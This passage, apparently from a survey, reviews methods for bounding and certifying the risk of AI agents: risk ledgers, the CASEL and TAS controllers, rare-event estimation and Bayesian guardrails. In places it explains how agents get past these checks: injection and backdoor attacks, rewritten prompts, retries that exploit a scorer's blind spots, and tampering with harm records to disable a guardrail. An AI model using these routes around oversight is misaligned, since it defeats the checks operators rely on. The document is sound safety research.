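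The proof doesn't require a fixed number of helpers or independent errors, but the allowances must account for any dependence between them. Suppose there is a 2% chance that all the helpers rely on a faulty tool that makes any deployment harmful. The first deployment then has a risk of at least 2%, so no valid allowance for that deployment fits within a 1% budget unless a test can rule out the fault.

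If an allowance is right only on average, a task can still exceed its risk budget. In Wang's counterexample, half the candidate actions have no risk and half have a risk of 2r, so a monitor that reports r for every candidate is right on average. But the agent may request approval only for the second half, perhaps because difficult cases are the ones that need special access. Each approved action then has a true risk of 2r. With r = 0.5% and a 1% budget, the governor approves two actions, counting each as 0.5%, but if their errors are independent, the chance of harm is about 2%.

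Selection can raise the risk much more than this. If one candidate in 100 has a 50% risk and the others have none, the average is again 0.5%, but an agent that selected only the dangerous ones would have a 50% chance of harm on its first action. Thresholds set from held-out data have the same problem if they are calibrated on all the actions an agent proposes rather than on those it selects for approval. Wang recommends calibrating with the same selection process the agent will use, but doesn't show how to learn valid allowances.

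If the steps and their allowances are fixed, each allowance only has to bound the average risk of its step as the agent actually carries it out, including the effect of any selection. The stricter condition covers agents that choose what to do next, and how much to do, based on what has already happened.

An agent can compare more helpers if it charges its risk budget for actions instead of for creating helpers. Wang simulated an agent with a 5% budget and a charge of 1%. When every helper incurred the charge on creation, the agent could compare only five. When only the selected helper incurred it, the best number to compare was 14, and the average value of the result, after a deduction for computation, rose from 0.697 to 0.737. The simulation assumed that 1% was still a valid allowance for the selected helper, and establishing this is the hard part in practice.

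Wang also uses a simple model to show what can happen without a ledger. Each authorised agent passes its authority to a certain average number of helpers, and each has an independent 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of any catastrophe is 1.2% if that average is 0.6, 9.7% if it is 1, and 52% if it is 1.4. In the last case, cutting each agent's risk to 0.001% still leaves a 51% chance of catastrophe, because the chain of authorised agents is about that likely to grow forever. A ledger with valid allowances would prevent this by blocking further grants of authority once the budget ran out.

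### CASEL

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, tested a ledger in a setting where risk estimates are imperfect and checks cost something. CASEL is a program that sits between an agent and its tools. For each proposed action it can choose one of six interventions: execute the action directly, verify it, try it in a sandbox, ask the user to clarify, ask a person to approve it, or abstain. It estimates the probability p that the action is wrong and the consequence c if it is, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then picks the intervention with the lowest value of

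m × p × c + weighted cost of computing and human attention

where m is the share of errors that remain after the intervention. The main simulation used four of the six.

| Intervention | Errors that remain | Computing cost | Available for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execute directly | 100% | 0 | All actions |
| Verify | 42% | 1.0 | All actions |
| Sandbox | 15% | 1.6 | Reversible changes |
| Ask for approval | 4% | 2.2 | Irreversible actions with a high estimated consequence |

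Zhang and colleagues assumed these values rather than measuring them. They tried clarification only in a side experiment and never tested abstention.

Each of 20 repetitions had 6,000 tasks of 20 actions. Of the actions, 58% only read data, 28% were reversible changes and 14% were irreversible. Some tasks were harder than others, so errors clustered within tasks. A task counted as harmful if it included at least one wrong action with a true consequence of 0.45 or more. All the methods in the next table except the agent with no checks used the same average amount of computation per action. The three gates rank actions by the quantity shown and give the highest-ranked ones the strongest available intervention.

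| Method | Harmful tasks | Average harm per task | Tasks without any error | Actions sent for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 32.76% | 0.428 | 29.5% | 0% |
| Gate: probability of error | 14.75% | 0.184 | 48.8% | 6.9% |
| Gate: consequence | 4.38% | 0.136 | 43.5% | 13.8% |
| Gate: probability × consequence | 5.82% | 0.120 | 46.3% | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 7.02% | 0.123 | 47.0% | 8.7% |
| CASEL, verification only | 15.53% | 0.194 | 46.6% | 0% |
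| CASEL with a task budget | 11.82% | 0.167 | 45.8% | 4.3% |

CASEL had less than half as many harmful tasks as the gate based on probability alone. The simple gate that multiplies probability by consequence had slightly fewer than CASEL but sent 45% more actions to a person. Most of CASEL's advantage came from stronger checks on changes to data, since with verification alone it did no better than the gate based on probability.

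Adding the budget raised the share of harmful tasks from 7.02% to 11.82%. The ledger added up p × c for every action that the agent executed directly, and blocked direct execution when the total would exceed 0.08. Zhang and colleagues tried a range of budgets, and with equal compute, CASEL did better without a budget than with any of them.

Suppose the ledger is full and the agent wants to look up a record, with a 5% chance of error and a consequence of 0.1. Verification uses one unit of computing and prevents 58% of the expected harm of 0.005, or 0.0029. In another task, the agent proposes an irreversible payment with a 10% chance of error and a consequence of 0.9. Approval uses 2.2 units and prevents 96% of the expected harm of 0.09, or about 0.039 per unit, more than 13 times as much as verifying the lookup. The controller must still verify the lookup because the ledger is full. To keep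 total computing the same, it has to do fewer checks elsewhere, and in the simulation the share of actions sent for approval fell by half.

The harm a check can prevent depends on the action being checked, not on the risks the agent took earlier. An operator who wants the least average harm for a given amount of checking should therefore give risk the same weight throughout a task. A ledger instead gives risk no extra weight while budget remains, then rules out direct execution once the budget is used up. This matters little if human attention is scarcer than computing power, because CASEL caused about as much harm with the ledger as without it for the same number of approvals.

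The ledger didn't guarantee that expected harm would stay within the budget, though such a guarantee might have made the misdirected checks acceptable. It would keep the expected harm from directly executed actions within the budget if each recorded p × c were at least the true expected harm, given everything known at the time. This is the PRV condition with expected harm in place of probability. The true expected harm was higher than the recorded figure for 54% of directly executed actions. This is unsurprising, since estimates that are right on average are often too low. Harm from these actions exceeded a budget of 0.04 by 10%, and a budget of 0.08 by 2%. The ledger also left out errors that got past verification, sandboxing or approval, and those errors caused about half of all the harm.

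The overshoots were small because the simulated estimates were fairly good. When Zhang and colleagues halved the estimated probabilities, CASEL's share of harmful tasks rose to 16.6% even without a ledger. The main methods ranked much the same, so the simulation is better evidence about how to allocate checks than about how often a real agent would do harm.

### Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety

Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, report better results for a shared budget, this time with real language models under attack. Their method, TAS, gives each task 20 points. Each tool call deducts points according to fixed rules and a risk score from another language model. The rules are based on factors such as whether the call contains personal data or sends something outside the organisation. Before any adjustment by the language model, a low-risk read uses 0.5 × 0.8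 = 0.4 points, so 50 of them exhaust the budget. Uploading a file to an internal address uses about 6 × 1.8 = 10.8 points.

Before each step, TAS samples 200 possible outputs for the proposed action and scores them. If a weighted average of roughly the worst 5% is within the points left in the budget, the agent can proceed. Otherwise, TAS rejects the action and has the agent try another. After about three failed retries, TAS ends the task with a safe default response.

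The next table shows how often attacks succeeded, averaged over four models: Llama 3 70B, Qwen2 72B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. A direct injection puts malicious instructions in the user's request, while an indirect one puts them in a tool's output. A backdoor attack uses a hidden trigger to set off planted behaviour.

| Attack | No defence | Best other defence | TAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 76.9% | 63.9% | 45.2% |
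| Indirect injection | 48.6% | 46.0% | 29.7% |
| Backdoor | 85.2% | 63.6% | 35.2% |

When not under attack, the agents scored 63.6% with TAS and 61.8% without it. On a second benchmark, AgentDojo, TAS reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.2 from 6.8% to 1.4% and left the model's usefulness almost unchanged. Agents with TAS used 2.34 times as much computation as undefended agents.

These improvements are substantial, but it isn't clear how much of them comes from sharing the budget. When Pan and colleagues removed the budget constraint, direct injections succeeded at least as often as with no defence. This shows that blocking risky steps helps, but not that one shared budget works better than a separate limit for each step.

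The lower rates don't amount to a bound either. The points aren't probabilities, and Pan and colleagues chose 20 because it balanced safety and usefulness well. Direct injections still succeeded 45% of the time, even though TAS checked the agent's steps against the budget. Even with perfect scores, a step can pass the check with up to a 5% chance of using more points than remain. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of five such steps does so could be up to 25%.

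The retries also favour actions whose risk the scorer underestimates, because when TAS rejects an action, the agent proposes others until one passes. PRV's condition requires an allowance to take this kind of selection into account. Pan and colleagues tested the effect of scoring errors by altering 10% of the scores at random, and successful direct injections rose only from 45.2% to 45.6%. But an attacker who studied the scorer could look for harmful actions that it always scores too low, and the measured rates are little guide to how often such attacks would succeed.

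### Where the allowances come from

A ledger guarantees a limit for the whole task only if every allowance is a true upper bound on the risk of the action the agent actually selected. Engineering can sometimes supply such a bound, as when a sandbox with no network connection makes data theft impossible and the allowance for that harm is zero. For actions with real consequences, the operator usually needs statistical evidence, which can be wrong. If all the allowances rest on one certificate, the certificate error δ adds to the limit for the whole task, just as it does for a single action, and making the allowances smaller doesn't reduce δ.

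If the allowances are only best estimates, the ledger is a way to choose which actions get extra checks, and the CASEL simulation suggests that it can be a poor one. In that case, the operator would probably do better to allocate checks by probability times consequence. To limit the risk of the whole task, the operator could then certify complete runs of the resulting system, if there are enough similar runs to label.

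## How small a probability can be verified, and when the bound stops holding

How many runs an operator has to label depends mostly on how small the limit is. Suppose an agent handles n independent cases without a single failure. If its failure probability is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np). At 95% confidence, the operator can rule out every p that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The boundary is where

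e^(−np) = 0.05, so p = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

| Limit to show | Clean trials, 95% confidence | Clean trials, 99% confidence | Time for the 95% test at 1,000 requests a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 460 | Less than a day |
| 0.0003 | 10,000 | 15,000 | 10 days |
| 0.00001 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 300 days |
| 0.000001 | 3 million | 4.6 million | 8 years |

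The request-handling agent needs a p below about 0.00001 to keep its daily chance of a large loss at 1%, and showing this takes 300,000 clean requests. Testing whole days takes just as many, because showing a 1% limit per day requires 300 clean days of 1,000 requests each. However, the whole-day result stays valid when errors cluster within a day. Someone also has to check that every request was clean, which takes 5,000 hours at a minute per request. With the Hoeffding margin, showing even the looser limit of 0.0003 would take about 17 million clean trials.

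An agent that meets the limit can easily fail such a test. If p is 0.0001, a third of the 0.0003 limit, the chance of 10,000 clean trials is 37%. To have a 95% chance of passing, the agent needs a p about 58 times smaller than the limit. An operator who plans a longer test can allow for some failures, since the bound is 4.7/n with one failure and 7.8/n with three. But the operator can't restart the test after each failure until one run is clean. An agent exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each time, and a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. Sequential certificates avoid this problem by accounting for repeated looks at the data.

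A clean record is also weak evidence about a future longer than the record. Suppose an observer initially considers every value of p equally likely and then sees 10,000 clean requests. The observer should see only about an even chance that the next 10,000 will all be clean.

### Ultra-reliable software

Engineers faced this problem decades ago with safety-critical software. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that some systems had to have a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour. By the rule of three, showing this takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would need about 340 years.

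Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) concluded that statistical methods can't establish reliability at this level. It found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the failures that programmers find and fix during testing, also need excessive testing. Another approach is to have separate teams each write a version of a program, so that one version can make up for another's mistakes. This relies on the versions failing independently, an assumption that Butler and Finelli considered problematic.

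The same difficulty arises if an operator uses two programs to check an agent's actions. If each misses one bad action in 1,000 and the misses are independent, both miss the same action once in a million. The operator can test each checker with a few thousand bad actions. But if the two were trained on similar data, they may miss the same actions, so the operator has to test the joint rate directly, and confirming a rate of one in a million takes three million bad actions.

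Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that ultrahigh reliability is often harder to demonstrate than to achieve. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more optimistic and argues that reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though doing so is probably not practical in every case. These views are compatible if the targets differ, since ordinary testing can easily verify a limit of 1% per task but not one in a billion.

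### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Several research groups have tried to estimate how often rare failures occur using fewer trials. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study led by Anthropic researchers, gives each query an elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be small but measurable even for a query that has never produced a bad response. The study then looks at how the highest elicitation probabilities grow with the number of queries.

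Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, suggests that −log Q(n) shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose that one query in 100 exceeds 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 exceeds 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, so it should shrink to about 2.7 for one query in 10,000 and 1.8 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then produce the behaviour nearly 2% of the time. (The actual method fits a line to the ten highest values.)

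Jones and colleagues tested this on queries that tried to get Claude models to explain how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more. Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, and the researchers could read that probability directly from the model's outputs.

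The forecasts extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set. They assume that future queries come from the same source as the test queries, and that the ten highest values already follow the pattern of the extreme tail. A rare type of query absent from the test set could break that pattern without warning.

### Making the failure more common

Importance sampling takes a different approach, which is to sample from a model that fails more often and then correct for the difference. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, create an unsafe version of a language model by adding a vector to its internal activations. They sample responses from this version and give each harmful one the weight

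probability under the real model / probability under the unsafe model

Suppose the real model gives a harmful response once in 10,000 times and the unsafe model gives one once in five, with each harmful response 2,000 times as likely under the unsafe model. Of 500 responses from the unsafe model, about 100 are harmful, and each gets a weight of 1/2,000. The estimate is therefore (100/2,000)/500, or 0.0001. In 500 responses from the real model, the operator would probably see no harmful ones.

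In tests on five open models, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling to produce matching estimates. It requires access to the model's parameters and a reliable judge of harm. The weights on the responses are rarely as even as in this example. If half of the real model's harmful responses are of a type the unsafe model almost never produces, 500 samples will probably miss that type and the estimate will be about half the true value. The method is still unbiased, but only because such a response occasionally appears with a very large weight.

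Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate much smaller probabilities. They train a copy of the model to produce the event, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. They tested this on 319 events whose probabilities they could estimate separately, mostly the appearance of a particular token (a word or part of one) in a short text. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷ in GPT-2 Small, 128 samples typically gave an estimate within a factor of about 15 in 95% of repetitions. Showing that a probability is below 10⁻⁸ using only trials in which the event doesn't occur would take 300 million samples.

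The method first needed 38,400 training samples for each event, so it saves computation only when events are rare. It also needs a training signal that points towards the event, which is easy to supply for a token but harder for something like "deletes the wrong database". When the event required three tokens in any order, the method reduced computation by at most a factor of eleven. Its diagnostic measures only the samples that the copy produced, so it can still give a good result if the copy never learns to produce a major type of failure.

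*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) instead repeatedly edits a completion and accepts or rejects each edit. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, this method found no examples of events with a probability below about 10⁻⁵.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the model unaltered. It generates many responses in parallel and, at intervals, copies the partial responses that seem more likely to end in harm and drops some of the others. It divides the original's weight among its copies, which keeps the estimate unbiased. For a toxic story with a probability of about 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, the average over 40 runs with the best settings was within 4% of the reference value. But the standard deviation between runs was larger than the probability, so a single run could be badly wrong. Those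 settings were only about twice as efficient as plain sampling.

An estimate of zero can be especially misleading. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that methods that search for triggering inputs often find none for the rarest events and so return zero. Another method treats parts of the model's activations as independent, which tends to make its estimates too high. The paper also finds that the ranking of methods depends on how heavily one penalises underestimates. An operator deciding whether to release an agent should probably prefer a method that tends to overestimate.

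These methods can show that an agent is too dangerous, or which of two agents fails more often. They can't yet replace failure-free trials for certifying an agent, because they don't provide an upper bound on its failure probability with a known chance of being wrong. The experiments cover single responses and multiple-choice answers, not long tasks with tools. Angell and colleagues describe an extension to conversations that uses a simulated user, but the estimate would then also depend on the simulation.

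### New kinds of input

Even a correct certificate covers only the conditions of the test. Suppose 95% of the invoices in the calibration data are domestic, with a false-action rate of 0.5%, and 5% are foreign, with a rate of 10%. The overall rate is just under 1%. If the firm expands abroad and foreign invoices reach 20%, the overall rate rises to 2.4%, even though the agent treats each type as before.

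If the operator knows the new shares, reweighting the old records can make the certificate valid again. Each foreign record counts four times and each domestic one 0.84 times. This reduces precision, so 10,000 weighted records give about as much as 6,800 unweighted ones. In *Certifying LLM Agent Risks in Diverse Scenarios*, Zhang and Kang mention existing methods that extend conformal guarantees to shifted data, but note that these require a loss that changes in only one direction with the threshold, a condition selective risk does not generally meet.

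Reweighting the records cannot correct for a type of invoice that is missing from them. If 5% of cases are of a new type and the agent gets all of them wrong, its error rate rises from 1% to almost 6%. The operator can refer such cases to a person until there are enough labelled examples to test the agent on. Verifying a 1% limit for that type takes at least 300 examples with no errors by the agent.

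Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) build this idea into the design of an agent in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. They define an operational design domain, the set of conditions for which engineers have certified the system. Outside it, the guarantees no longer apply, and the system restricts the plan or hands control to a person. In their example, a care robot skips a room that is closed for a clinical procedure. With this design, some work goes undone, and the program that decides whether conditions are normal can make errors. Gradual drift is harder to handle than a closed room, and they list it as an open problem.

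### A changed model

A certificate applies to the whole system that the operator tested, including the prompt, the tools and the sampling settings. If a provider updates the underlying model, the certificate lapses even though the operator has changed nothing.

To get a bound that holds for the new version, the developers have to test it. This takes little work if the records contain the right decision for each case, as they might for invoices, because a program can then compare the new decisions with the right ones. If the agent writes emails or code, someone has to label the new outputs. Developers who test several versions on the same cases also have to apply the Bonferroni correction, which raises the bound from 3/n to 5.3/n for ten versions. If they use the results to design the next version, the correction isn't enough, and they have to test that version on fresh cases.

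The operator can avoid new labels by capping how much more likely the new policy makes any action, as a quantiliser does. This works much less well for long outputs. If each token may become 1% more likely, the probability of a complete 1,000-token text can grow by a factor of about 21,000.

### An attacker who chooses the inputs

Suppose one ordinary input in ten million always makes the agent pay a fraudster. A test on three million ordinary inputs would probably find no failures, and a certificate that the failure probability is below one in a million would be correct. An attacker who finds that input would still succeed every time.

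An attacker may not have to search long for a prompt that makes a harmful answer likely. Angell and colleagues had another language model, Grok-3, rewrite harmful queries in 25 ways, without trying to get around any safeguards. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the worst rewrite raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B from about one in eight million to 28%. An attacker can also repeat the same query. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each of 313 harmful queries once, choosing the most likely token at each step, 1.6% of the queries produced a harmful answer. When it answered each query 10,000 times with random sampling, 74% of the queries produced at least one harmful answer.

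The forecasts by Jones and colleagues don't cover attackers who adapt to the model. Operators can certify the share of attacks that get through, as Rahman and colleagues do for tool calls, but the result applies only to attacks like those tested. Limiting the number of attempts also helps, but the operator doesn't know how often an undiscovered attack would succeed.

Protecting against every input requires limiting what the agent can do, regardless of what it reads. For example, the invoice agent could be restricted to paying accounts that an employee has approved. If the access control works, this removes the risk of payments to unapproved accounts, but each new supplier has to wait for an employee's approval. The agent could still pay an approved supplier the wrong amount.

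### Harms that the label misses

If a checking program detects 80% of harms, the rule of three gives a bound of 3/(0.8n), so showing a limit of 0.0003 takes 12,500 clean trials instead of 10,000. The operator has to know the detection rate to make this correction. If the checker misses one type of harm completely, no number of clean trials can bound the probability of that type.

One fix is to have experts review a random sample of the cases the checker passed. If they find no harm among m cases, the rate of missed harm is below 3/m at 95% confidence. Verifying a limit of 0.00001 this way again takes 300,000 reviews, this time by experts. The operator can instead plant known errors to measure the checker. If it catches all of 300 planted errors, it detects at least 99% of errors of that kind, at the same confidence. This takes far fewer cases, but real harms may not resemble the planted ones.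 Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could cause harm that evades detection.

The definition of harm can also change after the test. An operator who has kept the outputs can relabel them under the new definition, but outputs from importance sampling may be of little use because they come from a model altered to produce the old kind of harm. Liu and colleagues tested this by broadening their definition of a toxic story, which raised the probability of one from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. With the old samples, two methods that target the original definition gave estimates about 60% too low. Their own method, which samples from the original model, was off by 1% to 14%.

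### A Bayesian bound on harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a bound for each action that doesn't require independent, identically distributed data. It starts with a set of theories, each of which gives probabilities for what the agent will observe and for whether an action will cause harm. Each theory has a prior probability, which is its weight before any data arrive. After each observation, each theory's weight is multiplied by the probability the theory gave to that observation, and the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. A theory's rescaled weight is its posterior probability.

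A guardrail could block actions whose average harm probability, weighted by the posterior, is too high. But if the true theory has a low weight, the average can hide its warning. Bengio and colleagues therefore take the highest harm probability among the theories that remain plausible. They rank the theories by posterior and keep each one whose posterior is at least a share ρ of the running total, including itself. Here is an invented example for one proposed payment:

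| Theory | Posterior | Running total | Probability of harm | Kept at ρ = 0.05 | Kept at ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 0.1% | Yes | Yes |
| B | 30% | 90% | 0.5% | Yes | Yes |
| C | 8% | 98% | 4% | Yes | Yes |
| D | 2% | 100% | 60% | No | Yes |

The average harm probability is about 1.7%. Lowering ρ from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the bound from 4% to 60%, so a small change in what counts as plausible can determine whether the agent is allowed to pay.

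The proof uses the inverse of the true theory's posterior, which doesn't grow on average if the true theory generated the data. As with the gambler's accounts in Conformal Selective Acting, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. If ρ is smaller than δ times the prior, then with at least the same probability, the true theory always stays in the set and the true probability of harm never exceeds the bound.

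The bound holds for every possible action at every step, so the agent can't invalidate it by choosing unusual actions. In principle, the bound could supply the allowances that a risk ledger needs.

The prior determines how cautious the guardrail has to be. With a million equally likely theories and δ = 5%, ρ must be below 0.00000005. Suppose one theory predicts that each action has a 1% chance of harm, the true theory predicts none, and they agree on everything else. Each harmless action multiplies the dangerous theory's weight relative to the true one by 0.99. If the other theories already have negligible weight, it takes about 1,700 harmless actions to remove the dangerous theory from the set, compared with 300 under the rule of three. The 3 in 3/n in effect becomes 17 because the bound has to cover a million theories. Dropping the assumption of independent data therefore doesn't make rare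 harms easier to rule out.

Some theories that predict harm never lose weight. For example, a theory that predicts harm only in situations the agent has not tried fits the data as well as one that predicts no harm. If its prior is high enough, it can keep the agent out of those situations forever. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour.

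The guarantee also requires the true theory to be in the set and have a positive prior. If none of the theories allows for fraudsters who copy a supplier's letterhead, even the highest estimate of a payment's risk may be too low. Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound for independent data, using the theory with the highest product of posterior and harm probability. It holds after enough observations, but the theorem doesn't give the number required.

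The guardrails were tested in a simulated game with ten actions. Each action has ten known yes-or-no features, and a hidden list of ten yes-or-no values determines which features add to its reward. All 1,024 possible lists are equally likely at the start. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the game "explodes" and the episode ends, so the agent's pursuit of reward conflicts with safety. Episodes last at most 25 steps.

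Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail with ρ close to zero rejected almost every action, which prevented most explosions but left the agent with little reward. With ρ close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail based on the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. With 1,024 theories and δ = 5%, the proof requires ρ to be below about 0.00005, which is at the cautious end of the range. At larger values of ρ, the bound still exceeded the true harm probability more often than the theorem guarantees, but it usually underestimated the most dangerous actions, those with a 50% chance of an explosion.

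Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when the limit was 10% per action, because 25 independent actions at that limit give a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

The approach partly protects against faulty harm labels. Suppose one theory describes when harm occurs and another when the system records harm. As long as the records are accurate, the two theories make the same predictions, so the data can't favour either. With a small enough ρ, both are likely to stay in the set. If the theory about actual harm counts tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt. After a successful attempt, the data would favour the theory about recorded harm, and the protection could disappear.

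Applying the bound to a real agent would involve far too many theories to list. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to approximate the posterior, but the proof doesn't cover the network's errors. An agent that searches for high rewards could then find actions whose risk the network underestimates. The researchers leave open how to correct for this.
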